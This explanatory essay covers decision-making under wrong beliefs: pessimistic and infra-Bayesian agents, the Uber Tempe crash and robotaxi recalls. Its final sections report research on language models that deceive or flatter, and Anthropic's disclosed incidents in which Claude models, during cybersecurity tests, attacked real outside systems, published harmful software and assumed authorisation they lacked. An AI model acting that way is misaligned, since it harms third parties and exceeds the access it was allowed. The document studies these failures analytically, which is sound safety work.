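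A pessimistic agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so it has trouble learning. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose the action instead. At each step the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

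They prove that, over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior weight of one special model. This model agrees with the true dynamics until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can separate the two, so if β is high enough, the special model stays in the agent's set. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers. A dogmatic prior uses the same kind of "hell" to trap an agent in a bad policy, but here it prevents new accidents. The designers don't need to describe E or even to have thought of it.

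If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a probability below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999, and the agent then has to plan for extremely improbable models. Letting the mentor act alone at first helps, because data that support the true model also support the special one. The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent also tends to avoid causing a beneficial event that has never happened before.

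The proofs assume that the agent's model classes contain the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The first assumption isn't very restrictive if the class contains every computable world, but no real computer could then run the agent. Cohen and Hutter also give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and the theorem doesn't cover accidents that the mentor causes.

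### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe, so the truth easily falls outside the model class. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of distributions. Such a hypothesis can be precise about some features of the world and leave the rest open. The truth then only has to be consistent with one of the hypotheses, and the agent judges each policy by how it performs under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy.

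For example, one hypothesis might be that each cart's probability of being fast lies between 0 and 0.01, without specifying how it varies with the weather, the time of day or the robot's past behaviour. A second might be that the probability lies between 0 and 0.3. If the first is true, crossing is worth at least 9 per cart. If only the second is true, the best guaranteed value is 8 per cart, from waiting.

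Appel and Kosoy study agents that have such a list and don't know which hypotheses are true. They measure regret as how far the agent's payoff falls short of the most it could guarantee if it knew a true hypothesis. For learning problems with finitely many states and actions, their algorithm's total regret over T episodes grows roughly in proportion to √T. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average regret per episode therefore falls to about a tenth, whereas the best previous bound for this setting only guaranteed a fall to about a fifth. If the first hypothesis were true, the crossing robot's average payoff would approach at least 9, even if the carts' behaviour kept changing in response to the robot.

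The result extends *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which covered simpler problems in which the state doesn't change. Neither paper provides an efficient algorithm for the general case. The guarantee assumes that, under each hypothesis, the worst case is the same in every episode, whatever happened before. This assumption fails for a robot that a single collision can destroy.

Under a worst-case criterion, the most harmful distribution can change when new information arrives, so an agent that applied Bayes' rule to each distribution might abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording the reward each distribution assigned to the outcomes that didn't happen. If the set of distributions contains only one, the result is the same as with Bayes' rule.

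In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a simple gambling problem. One option pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In risky worlds, the better-looking option also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent used no such probability and planned for the worse of the two cases, risky or not. Regret in the table is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

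| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution made a large difference when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong and no difference when the prior was right. Adding Thompson sampling to the agent with the wrong prior barely helped, leaving its catastrophe rate at 64.5%. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did nearly as badly as it could, choosing the worse option 99 times out of 100 in a typical run, judging by the figures.

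Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent both the safe and the risky worlds as hypotheses, so the true world was always among them. The experiment therefore shows that the agent is protected when its prior gives the true world too little weight. It doesn't test the harder case that motivates the theory, in which nobody has thought of the danger. They also acknowledge that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change.

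### The cost of caution and the use of a fallback

In the same experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 39 points more than the Bayesian one in a typical run in mostly safe worlds. The Bayesian agent had catastrophes at a rate of 1.5%, and each one lost it 1,000 points, for an average loss of about 15 points per run. Caution would have come out ahead only if each catastrophe had lost the agent more than about 2,600 points. Chris Gaskett similarly found in 2003, as Cohen and Hutter recount, that planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

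In the version where speed is hidden, caution can trap the robot just as a pessimistic prior can. Even if its estimate of 0.01 is exactly right, an ambiguity set that extends to 0.03 makes it wait for every cart, so it never collects the data it needs to shrink the set.

A planner can avoid much of this loss by acting on its best guess while it still has a safe way out. Suppose a cart appears 14 metres away when the robot is one second from the lane, and carts never exceed 3 m/s. The robot needs 5 seconds to clear the lane, and the cart could arrive after 4.7. A worst-case planner that has to commit to a plan at once therefore waits for every cart and earns 8.

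Now suppose the robot can drive up to the edge, measure the cart's speed on the way, and stop there if necessary. After one second, a slow cart is 13 metres away. Even if it speeds up to 3 m/s immediately, it needs 4.3 seconds to arrive, so the robot can cross safely in 4 seconds. A fast cart is only 11 metres away and could arrive after 3.7 seconds, so the robot stops. The robot now crosses in front of 80% of carts and earns 9.6 on average, and it is as well protected against the worst case as the robot that always waits.

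This works because the robot can stop at the edge, where it is safe whatever the cart does. A car in moving traffic may have no such place to stop. Once the robot has entered the lane, its safety depends on the cart not exceeding its assumed top speed. If the slow cart could accelerate to 3.5 m/s, it would reach the robot after 3.7 seconds, before the robot was across.

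## Road vehicles that predicted movement wrongly

A road vehicle's planner must make assumptions about how other road users move. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself along a street in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph (20 m/s). It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software's design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

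The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the software's predictions moment by moment. The board's conclusions are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### How the Tempe car predicted movement

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path by these rules:

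- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions.
- Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its tracking history and started again from the new class.
- An "other" object had no goal. The software treated it as static and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.
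- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

So the software could in principle have predicted that someone would cross in the middle of a block, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
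|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
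| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car was still more than 100 metres from the point of impact when it first detected the pedestrian. For the next four seconds, none of the paths the software predicted for her crossed the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated her as a static object and planned to steer around her. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the car no longer had room to steer past her.

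The software only then detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this delay, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

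### The prior, the evidence and the brakes

The software's wrong prior was in the goals it assigned to the woman. Whatever class it gave her, it predicted that she would either stay still or move along a lane, so its possible predictions did not include her actual movement. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it continuously classified her as a bicycle, which gave it a second of usable tracking history. A person walking at 1.5 m/s would move 1.5 metres sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted travel along the left lane. This suggests that the assigned goal outweighed the observed movement, although the NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on many more factors than the timeline shows.

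The software made a different error when it discarded the tracking history: it failed to use evidence, and returned to its starting assumptions each time it changed her class. Her past positions were the same whether she was a vehicle or a bicycle. A Bayesian planner would have kept them and compared how well each class explained them. Even a simple prediction that she would keep her speed and direction would probably have placed her in the car's lane well before the 1.2-second mark. The repeated changes of class were also a sign that no class fitted well, which a monitor of prediction errors might have used as a reason to slow down.

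Correcting only one of these errors might not have been enough. If the software had included crossing the road as a possible goal, each reset would still have erased the evidence for it. Keeping the history would have helped only if the software could use it to override the goal it had assigned.

The braking rules made the late prediction much more harmful, though they involved neither error. When the software recognised the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left. Tempe police found that it could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes worked instantly. If the brakes took a fifth of a second to work, it would have hit the woman at about 14 mph instead of 39. But if it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the jerk limit made the deceleration build up slowly. Removing the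 one-second suppression would therefore have helped much less unless Uber also raised the jerk limit.

A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, also suggests that a late prediction did not have to be fatal. The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with ideal sensors. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

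Uber had suppressed braking because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In April 2024, a test car from the robotaxi company Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. However, Uber's design relied on an attentive operator to intervene when the system did not brake.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators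 and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works, as contributing factors. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked in an emergency even if this could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's emergency braking on. With the higher jerk limit and no suppression, the Tempe car would have hit the woman at just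 over 20 mph, even without predicting her path any earlier.

When Uber ran the crash data through software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres. It predicted that she would cross and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The changes therefore worked on this crash, but engineers had already studied it closely. Uber also reported that the changes had not increased false alarms, but its evidence came from driving at up to 25 mph, well below the car's speed in Tempe.

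### Recalls that name a wrong prediction

In the United States, companies report safety defects in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In several reports, a company linked a collision to how its vehicle had wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement, and the recall consisted of a software update.

In a case resembling Tempe, the software inferred a driver's goal from the lane the driver was in. In June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a right-turn and bus lane, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the driverless car predicted that the other car would turn right into its path, so it braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other car went straight on and hit it. The other car's lane suggested a right turn, but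 its speed was arguably evidence against one. Cruise defended the braking as the option with the least potential for a serious collision at the time.

The following March, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one from the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software assumed the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow. The software gave this assumption more weight than the rear section's visible movement. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

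Zoox filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) with NHTSA after a collision in Las Vegas. According to the report, if a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox vehicle travelling at over 40 mph might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going. The Zoox vehicle could then plan a path around that expected movement and be unable to respond in time. A planner that gave more weight to the possibility that the car would stop might have chosen a path that was safe either way.

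A fleet can also repeat an error before anyone corrects it. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A second Waymo hit the same pickup several minutes later. Neither collision injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software may have incorrectly predicted the towed vehicle's motion, but did not say what motion it had predicted. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions.

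Changing how a planner predicts others can cause failures in parts of the software that previously worked. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle, so they drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), where it linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

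Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. The changed predictions may therefore not have been the only cause of the violations.

### Closed freeway lanes

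The cause is less clear in Waymo's two freeway recalls of 2026. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

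In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars were wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has a wrong belief about its situation, but one that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid a lesser hazard may have correct beliefs and weigh the possible outcomes wrongly. For the April events, Waymo reported that the cars had failed to recognise the closure signs. For the May events, the "and/or" leaves both explanations open, and Waymo left the form's cause section blank. The filing doesn't describe how the cars expected workers or other vehicles to move, so it is not evidence of a wrong motion prediction.

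The new software addressed both possibilities. It was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone, which could help even when it could not confirm that the zone was there.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, based on Waymo's second filing. On 6 November Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the end of November it was still working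 on a permanent fix.

New incidents followed each of the three rounds of changes. This suggests that Waymo had not found a general solution, but nobody can tell whether the changes made incidents rarer without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but this description also doesn't explain why they did so.

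Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars respond to officers who direct traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked, and a collision followed. The simulated car that lost track of a possible pedestrian behind a bus also went wrong when its view was blocked. Claims Journal does not report what Waymo's software believed after it lost sight of the officer.

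### The overall safety record

Recall reports describe failures but rarely include how often the same software worked. Cruise, however, said its driverless cars had made more than 123,560 left turns across oncoming traffic, with only one incident of the kind it reported.

According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same amount of driving. The figure is the company's own and depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But Waymo's cars would have a higher serious crash rate than human drivers only if the company had overestimated the human rate more than twentyfold. Claims Journal also reports Waymo's claim that its technology greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries.

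These claims suggest that Waymo's cars are safer on average than human drivers where they operate, even with the prediction errors in the recall reports. They are weaker evidence about particular situations. For example, the autumn freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of serious crashes would not include them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still judged them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were in the construction zones. Separately, NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

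Uber had far less evidence before the Tempe crash. Its records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, a bent post and a parked car. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had carried the same risk of a fatal crash, 50,000 trips without one would have shown with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about one in 17,000 per trip.

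## Language-model agents with wrong beliefs about their surroundings

The software in the Tempe car gave every object a class and a predicted path, so investigators could later read its predictions. A language-model agent chooses its actions by generating text and usually keeps no such record of its beliefs. Researchers have to infer them from its written reasoning, its answers to questions, its internal activity or its actions, and these sources can suggest different beliefs. This makes it hard to tell whether a wrong belief caused a bad action.

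One way around the problem is to give the agent its beliefs, as Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did in *Epistemic Traps*. They tested whether Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an action and a belief support each other, can explain misbehaviour in language models. They argue that deception, flattery and invented facts can be the best choices for an agent with a wrong model of the world, and that this is why such behaviour survives training.

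### A game with a risk of detection

In their model of deception, an agent repeatedly chooses between an honest action, which always pays 10, and a deceptive one. Deception pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if a security system detects it. If the probability of detection is p, deception is worth

100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

This is more than 10 when p is below 0.45. Xu and colleagues assume that the true p is higher, so honesty is the better choice. The agent knows the payoffs but not p, and its model class contains only values of p between a lower and an upper limit. Its long-run behavior depends on those limits.

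| Values of p in the model class | Equilibrium action | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|
| All below 0.45 | Deceive | Deceive |
| Some below and some above 0.45 | Be honest | Both |
| All above 0.45 | Be honest | Be honest |

An agent whose values all lie below 0.45 keeps deceiving no matter how often the system detects it, just as the robot whose designer capped p at 0.015 keeps crossing. If all the values lie above 0.45, no belief the agent can hold makes deception attractive.

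In the middle row, an agent that kept deceiving would learn that p is above 0.45 and stop, so deception is not an equilibrium. But an honest agent learns nothing about p, so it could still hold a belief optimistic enough to justify deception. Deception is therefore *rationalizable*, which means that it belongs to a set of actions that are each optimal under some belief that fits data from actions in the set.

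Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on which beliefs the agent can hold, not on the true risk. They therefore propose "subjective model engineering", or building agents that cannot represent the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. They suggest, for instance, choosing training data that prevents such beliefs or disabling the parts of a network that represent a low risk of detection.

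This protection would depend on the size of the payoffs. Suppose the lowest risk an agent can represent is 0.9. At the payoffs above, it is always honest. But if the payoff for successful deception were above 1,000, the agent would deceive whenever it put the risk at 0.9, because at 1,000 the expected payoff of deception is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 10, the same as for honesty. The designer would therefore have to know in advance the most the agent could gain from deception.

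### Six models and three prompts

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, which are all much weaker than the best current models. Each run of the game lasted 50 steps, and at each step the model saw the actions and results of the last ten. They tested eleven values of the true risk, from 0 to 1, and ran each combination of model, risk and type of agent ten times with different random seeds.

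A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, set each agent's beliefs. The "overconfident" agent was a hacker who put the risk below 10%, and the "pessimistic" agent was a cautious security researcher who put it above 90%. The "conflicted" agent had to estimate the risk from how often the system had detected it, but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%.

In the last 20 steps, the overconfident agents deceived almost every time, even when the system detected every attempt. The pessimistic agents almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. The conflicted agents deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when it was above 0.45. All six models showed this pattern.

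### Obedience to the prompt

The prompts may have produced these results without changing any of the model's beliefs. The overconfident agent's prompt includes the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", and the pessimistic agent's prompt makes safety the agent's highest priority, which is a goal rather than a belief. A model that followed these instructions would behave the same way, whatever risk it would otherwise have inferred.

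When the true risk was 100%, the overconfident agent had typically seen ten detections in a row. If the risk were below 10%, such a run would have a probability of less than one in ten billion. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can make a model act against overwhelming evidence. It is much weaker evidence that beliefs acquired in training would have the same effect. The results for the pessimistic agents are even less informative about learning, because these agents hardly ever tried deception and so saw almost nothing that contradicted their prompt.

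Changing the payoffs could help show whether a model is acting on its belief about the risk or just following instructions. If the penalty for detection were 1,000 instead of 100, an agent that estimated the risk of detection at 10% would expect 90 − 100 = −10 from deception and would choose honesty. A model that was only playing the role of a reckless hacker might still deceive. Xu and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

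### What a short memory does

Xu and colleagues take the conflicted agents' continued deception as confirmation that deception remains rationalizable. However, the theorem they rely on shows only that any action an agent keeps returning to in the long run must be rationalizable, and a rationalizable action need not last.

In the middle case, a Bayesian agent with a full memory would eventually stop deceiving for good if it considers only the next payoff and its prior gives some weight to every part of the range between its limits. If it deceived infinitely often, its estimate would settle on the true risk or on its upper limit. Both are above 0.45, so it would stop. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to all values from 0.1 to 0.6 starts with an estimate of 0.35 and deceives. Two detections in a row raise the estimate to 0.452, and the agent is honest from then on.

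Suppose the same agent remembers only ten steps. After nine honest steps, the first detection drops out of its memory, its estimate falls to 0.41, and it deceives again. If the system detects every attempt, the agent ends up deceiving on two of every eleven steps (18%) indefinitely.

Forgetting could therefore explain why the conflicted agents did not settle on honesty, but this is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding. Xu and colleagues used a ten-step window throughout, and their models may not have updated their beliefs like Bayesians. Rerunning the game with the whole history in the prompt would test the explanation.

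The window also complicates the paper's experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the underlying theory, an agent believes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of corrections with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who usually approve of both. Suppose users approve of 90% of corrections and 60% of agreements. An agent that always agrees will settle on θ = 0.6, conclude that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, and keep agreeing. If users approve of both less than half the time, the results of each action lead the agent to expect more approval from the other, so it keeps switching.

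Xu and colleagues gave the six models false claims from a user, such as that the earth is flat, and scored each reply 0 or 1, with preset approval rates for corrections and for agreement. The models reliably corrected the user when the approval rate was above 50% for corrections and below 50% for agreement. Their behaviour varied more between runs when both rates were high, and they switched between correcting and agreeing most when both were low.

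An agent with a correct model could produce a similar pattern if it never experimented and had a short memory. Suppose it keeps a separate estimate for each action, starting at 0.5. If its first action wins approval 60% of the time, it will often stay with that action and never learn that the other is better. If both actions usually fail, it will abandon whichever one it is using, and within ten steps it will have forgotten why it abandoned the other. The paper's benchmark is an agent that already knows both approval rates, so the comparison does not rule out this explanation.

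### Real systems that models took for part of a test

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which asked each model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Nobody had chosen what the models would believe, and researchers had to work it out afterwards.

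| Model | What happened | How its reasoning described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | It lost its target, entered an unrelated company's system, and later stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
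| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It tried to end an impossible task, failed, and entered an outsider's system | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the Opus 4.6 case was discovered, describes models that treated real systems as part of the exercise because their prompt said they had no internet access. It calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model. It still criticises how far Mythos 5 went, regardless of what the model believed.

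By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task among the causes of the incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error.

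When a model writes that everything is simulated and then does something harmful, it may have been mistaken and acted as it would in a real simulation. Alternatively, its tendency to keep working on the task may have shaped the belief it stated, so that the belief served as a justification. Either could produce the same transcript, so Anthropic had to run further experiments to tell which had occurred.

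### The same evidence in and out of context

In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown, one at a time, the outputs that the model had received during the incident. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

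Bias explains only part of the gap. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, and they had not seen the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance justified starting with a high probability of a simulation. But even if the odds started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each independent output was only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten outputs would have made the odds about even, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

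A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could be evidence against the hypothesis that an agent is using a copy. The internal research model settled on a hypothesis of this kind after a long investigation. An agent that takes such a hypothesis seriously has an identification failure, and it has to consider what happens if the hypothesis is false. If its payoffs were the same as the crossing robot's, a probability of harm above 2% would be enough reason to stop.

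In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was still proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, although the question contained no new evidence. When they challenged it after it had admitted some possibility of harm, it returned to certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Its answers also became less accurate over time. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had chosen its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to 15% by about action 250 and was near zero when the model published the harmful software, despite the evidence that had accumulated by then.

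The system twice replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary to save space. The share fell to near zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the stated belief seems to have depended partly on how the history was summarized.

Acknowledgements of harm were also more common when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). A belief based only on evidence about the target would not change with the reader. Anthropic describes the difference as small, and it also found only a slight drop in acknowledgements right after dangerous actions.

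Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words gave weaker evidence. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, there was an internal signal that the environment was real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own.

### Edited transcripts

If a false belief causes an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts shortly before harmful decisions and letting the models continue many times.

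| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | No significant change in harmful actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | Acted on its system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
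| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | Acted on it in 23%, almost always without changing anything |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Never acted on it |

The stronger signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote, just before committing to its plan, that the target might be real. The share rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time. So it was not acting only because it was sure that nothing was real, but it did respond to an unambiguous statement. An agent that needed near certainty of harm before it stopped would behave this way, and that is a fault in how it weighs outcomes. The result does not, by itself, show that the task had distorted the model's belief.

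In follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 usually answered that the company was real and that it was authorised to enter the company's system. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that it had no authorisation. It had inferred permission from the company's name and from being able to reach the system, and it almost never examined that inference. Correctly believing that the system was real therefore did not protect the company, because Opus 4.7 also wrongly believed that it had permission to enter.

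Another possible cause is the model's tendency to continue what it is already doing. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. A Bayesian would not give the reminder less weight after those turns, because the model's own actions contain no information about which systems are in scope. Anthropic suspects that this tendency also affected how the model read new evidence.

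These replays all began from transcripts that already contained many actions, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in the comparisons than in the individual percentages.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model provides the best evidence that belief affected behaviour. It attacked an outside system while calling it simulated, then recognised a real company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, the model's developer cited this as a reason for cautious optimism.

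The September replays were less encouraging. When the model continued from the same point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

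When the researchers edited the transcript to replace the real company name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. It always backed off when they began its reasoning by stating that the situation was real, and never when they began it by stating that the internet was simulated. So for this model, the belief in its reasoning did control its actions.

The model had still reached this belief in a biased way. During its investigation, it counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a separate copy counted 66%. The company also gave the model a way to end the task without penalty if a technical fault had made success impossible. In every replay, the model took this option within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Both readings of the incident can therefore be right: the pressure to continue led the model to a false belief, which then allowed the attack.

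### A case without a configuration error

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to transcripts and employees for its own investigation, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, so it is not an independent check on the incidents.

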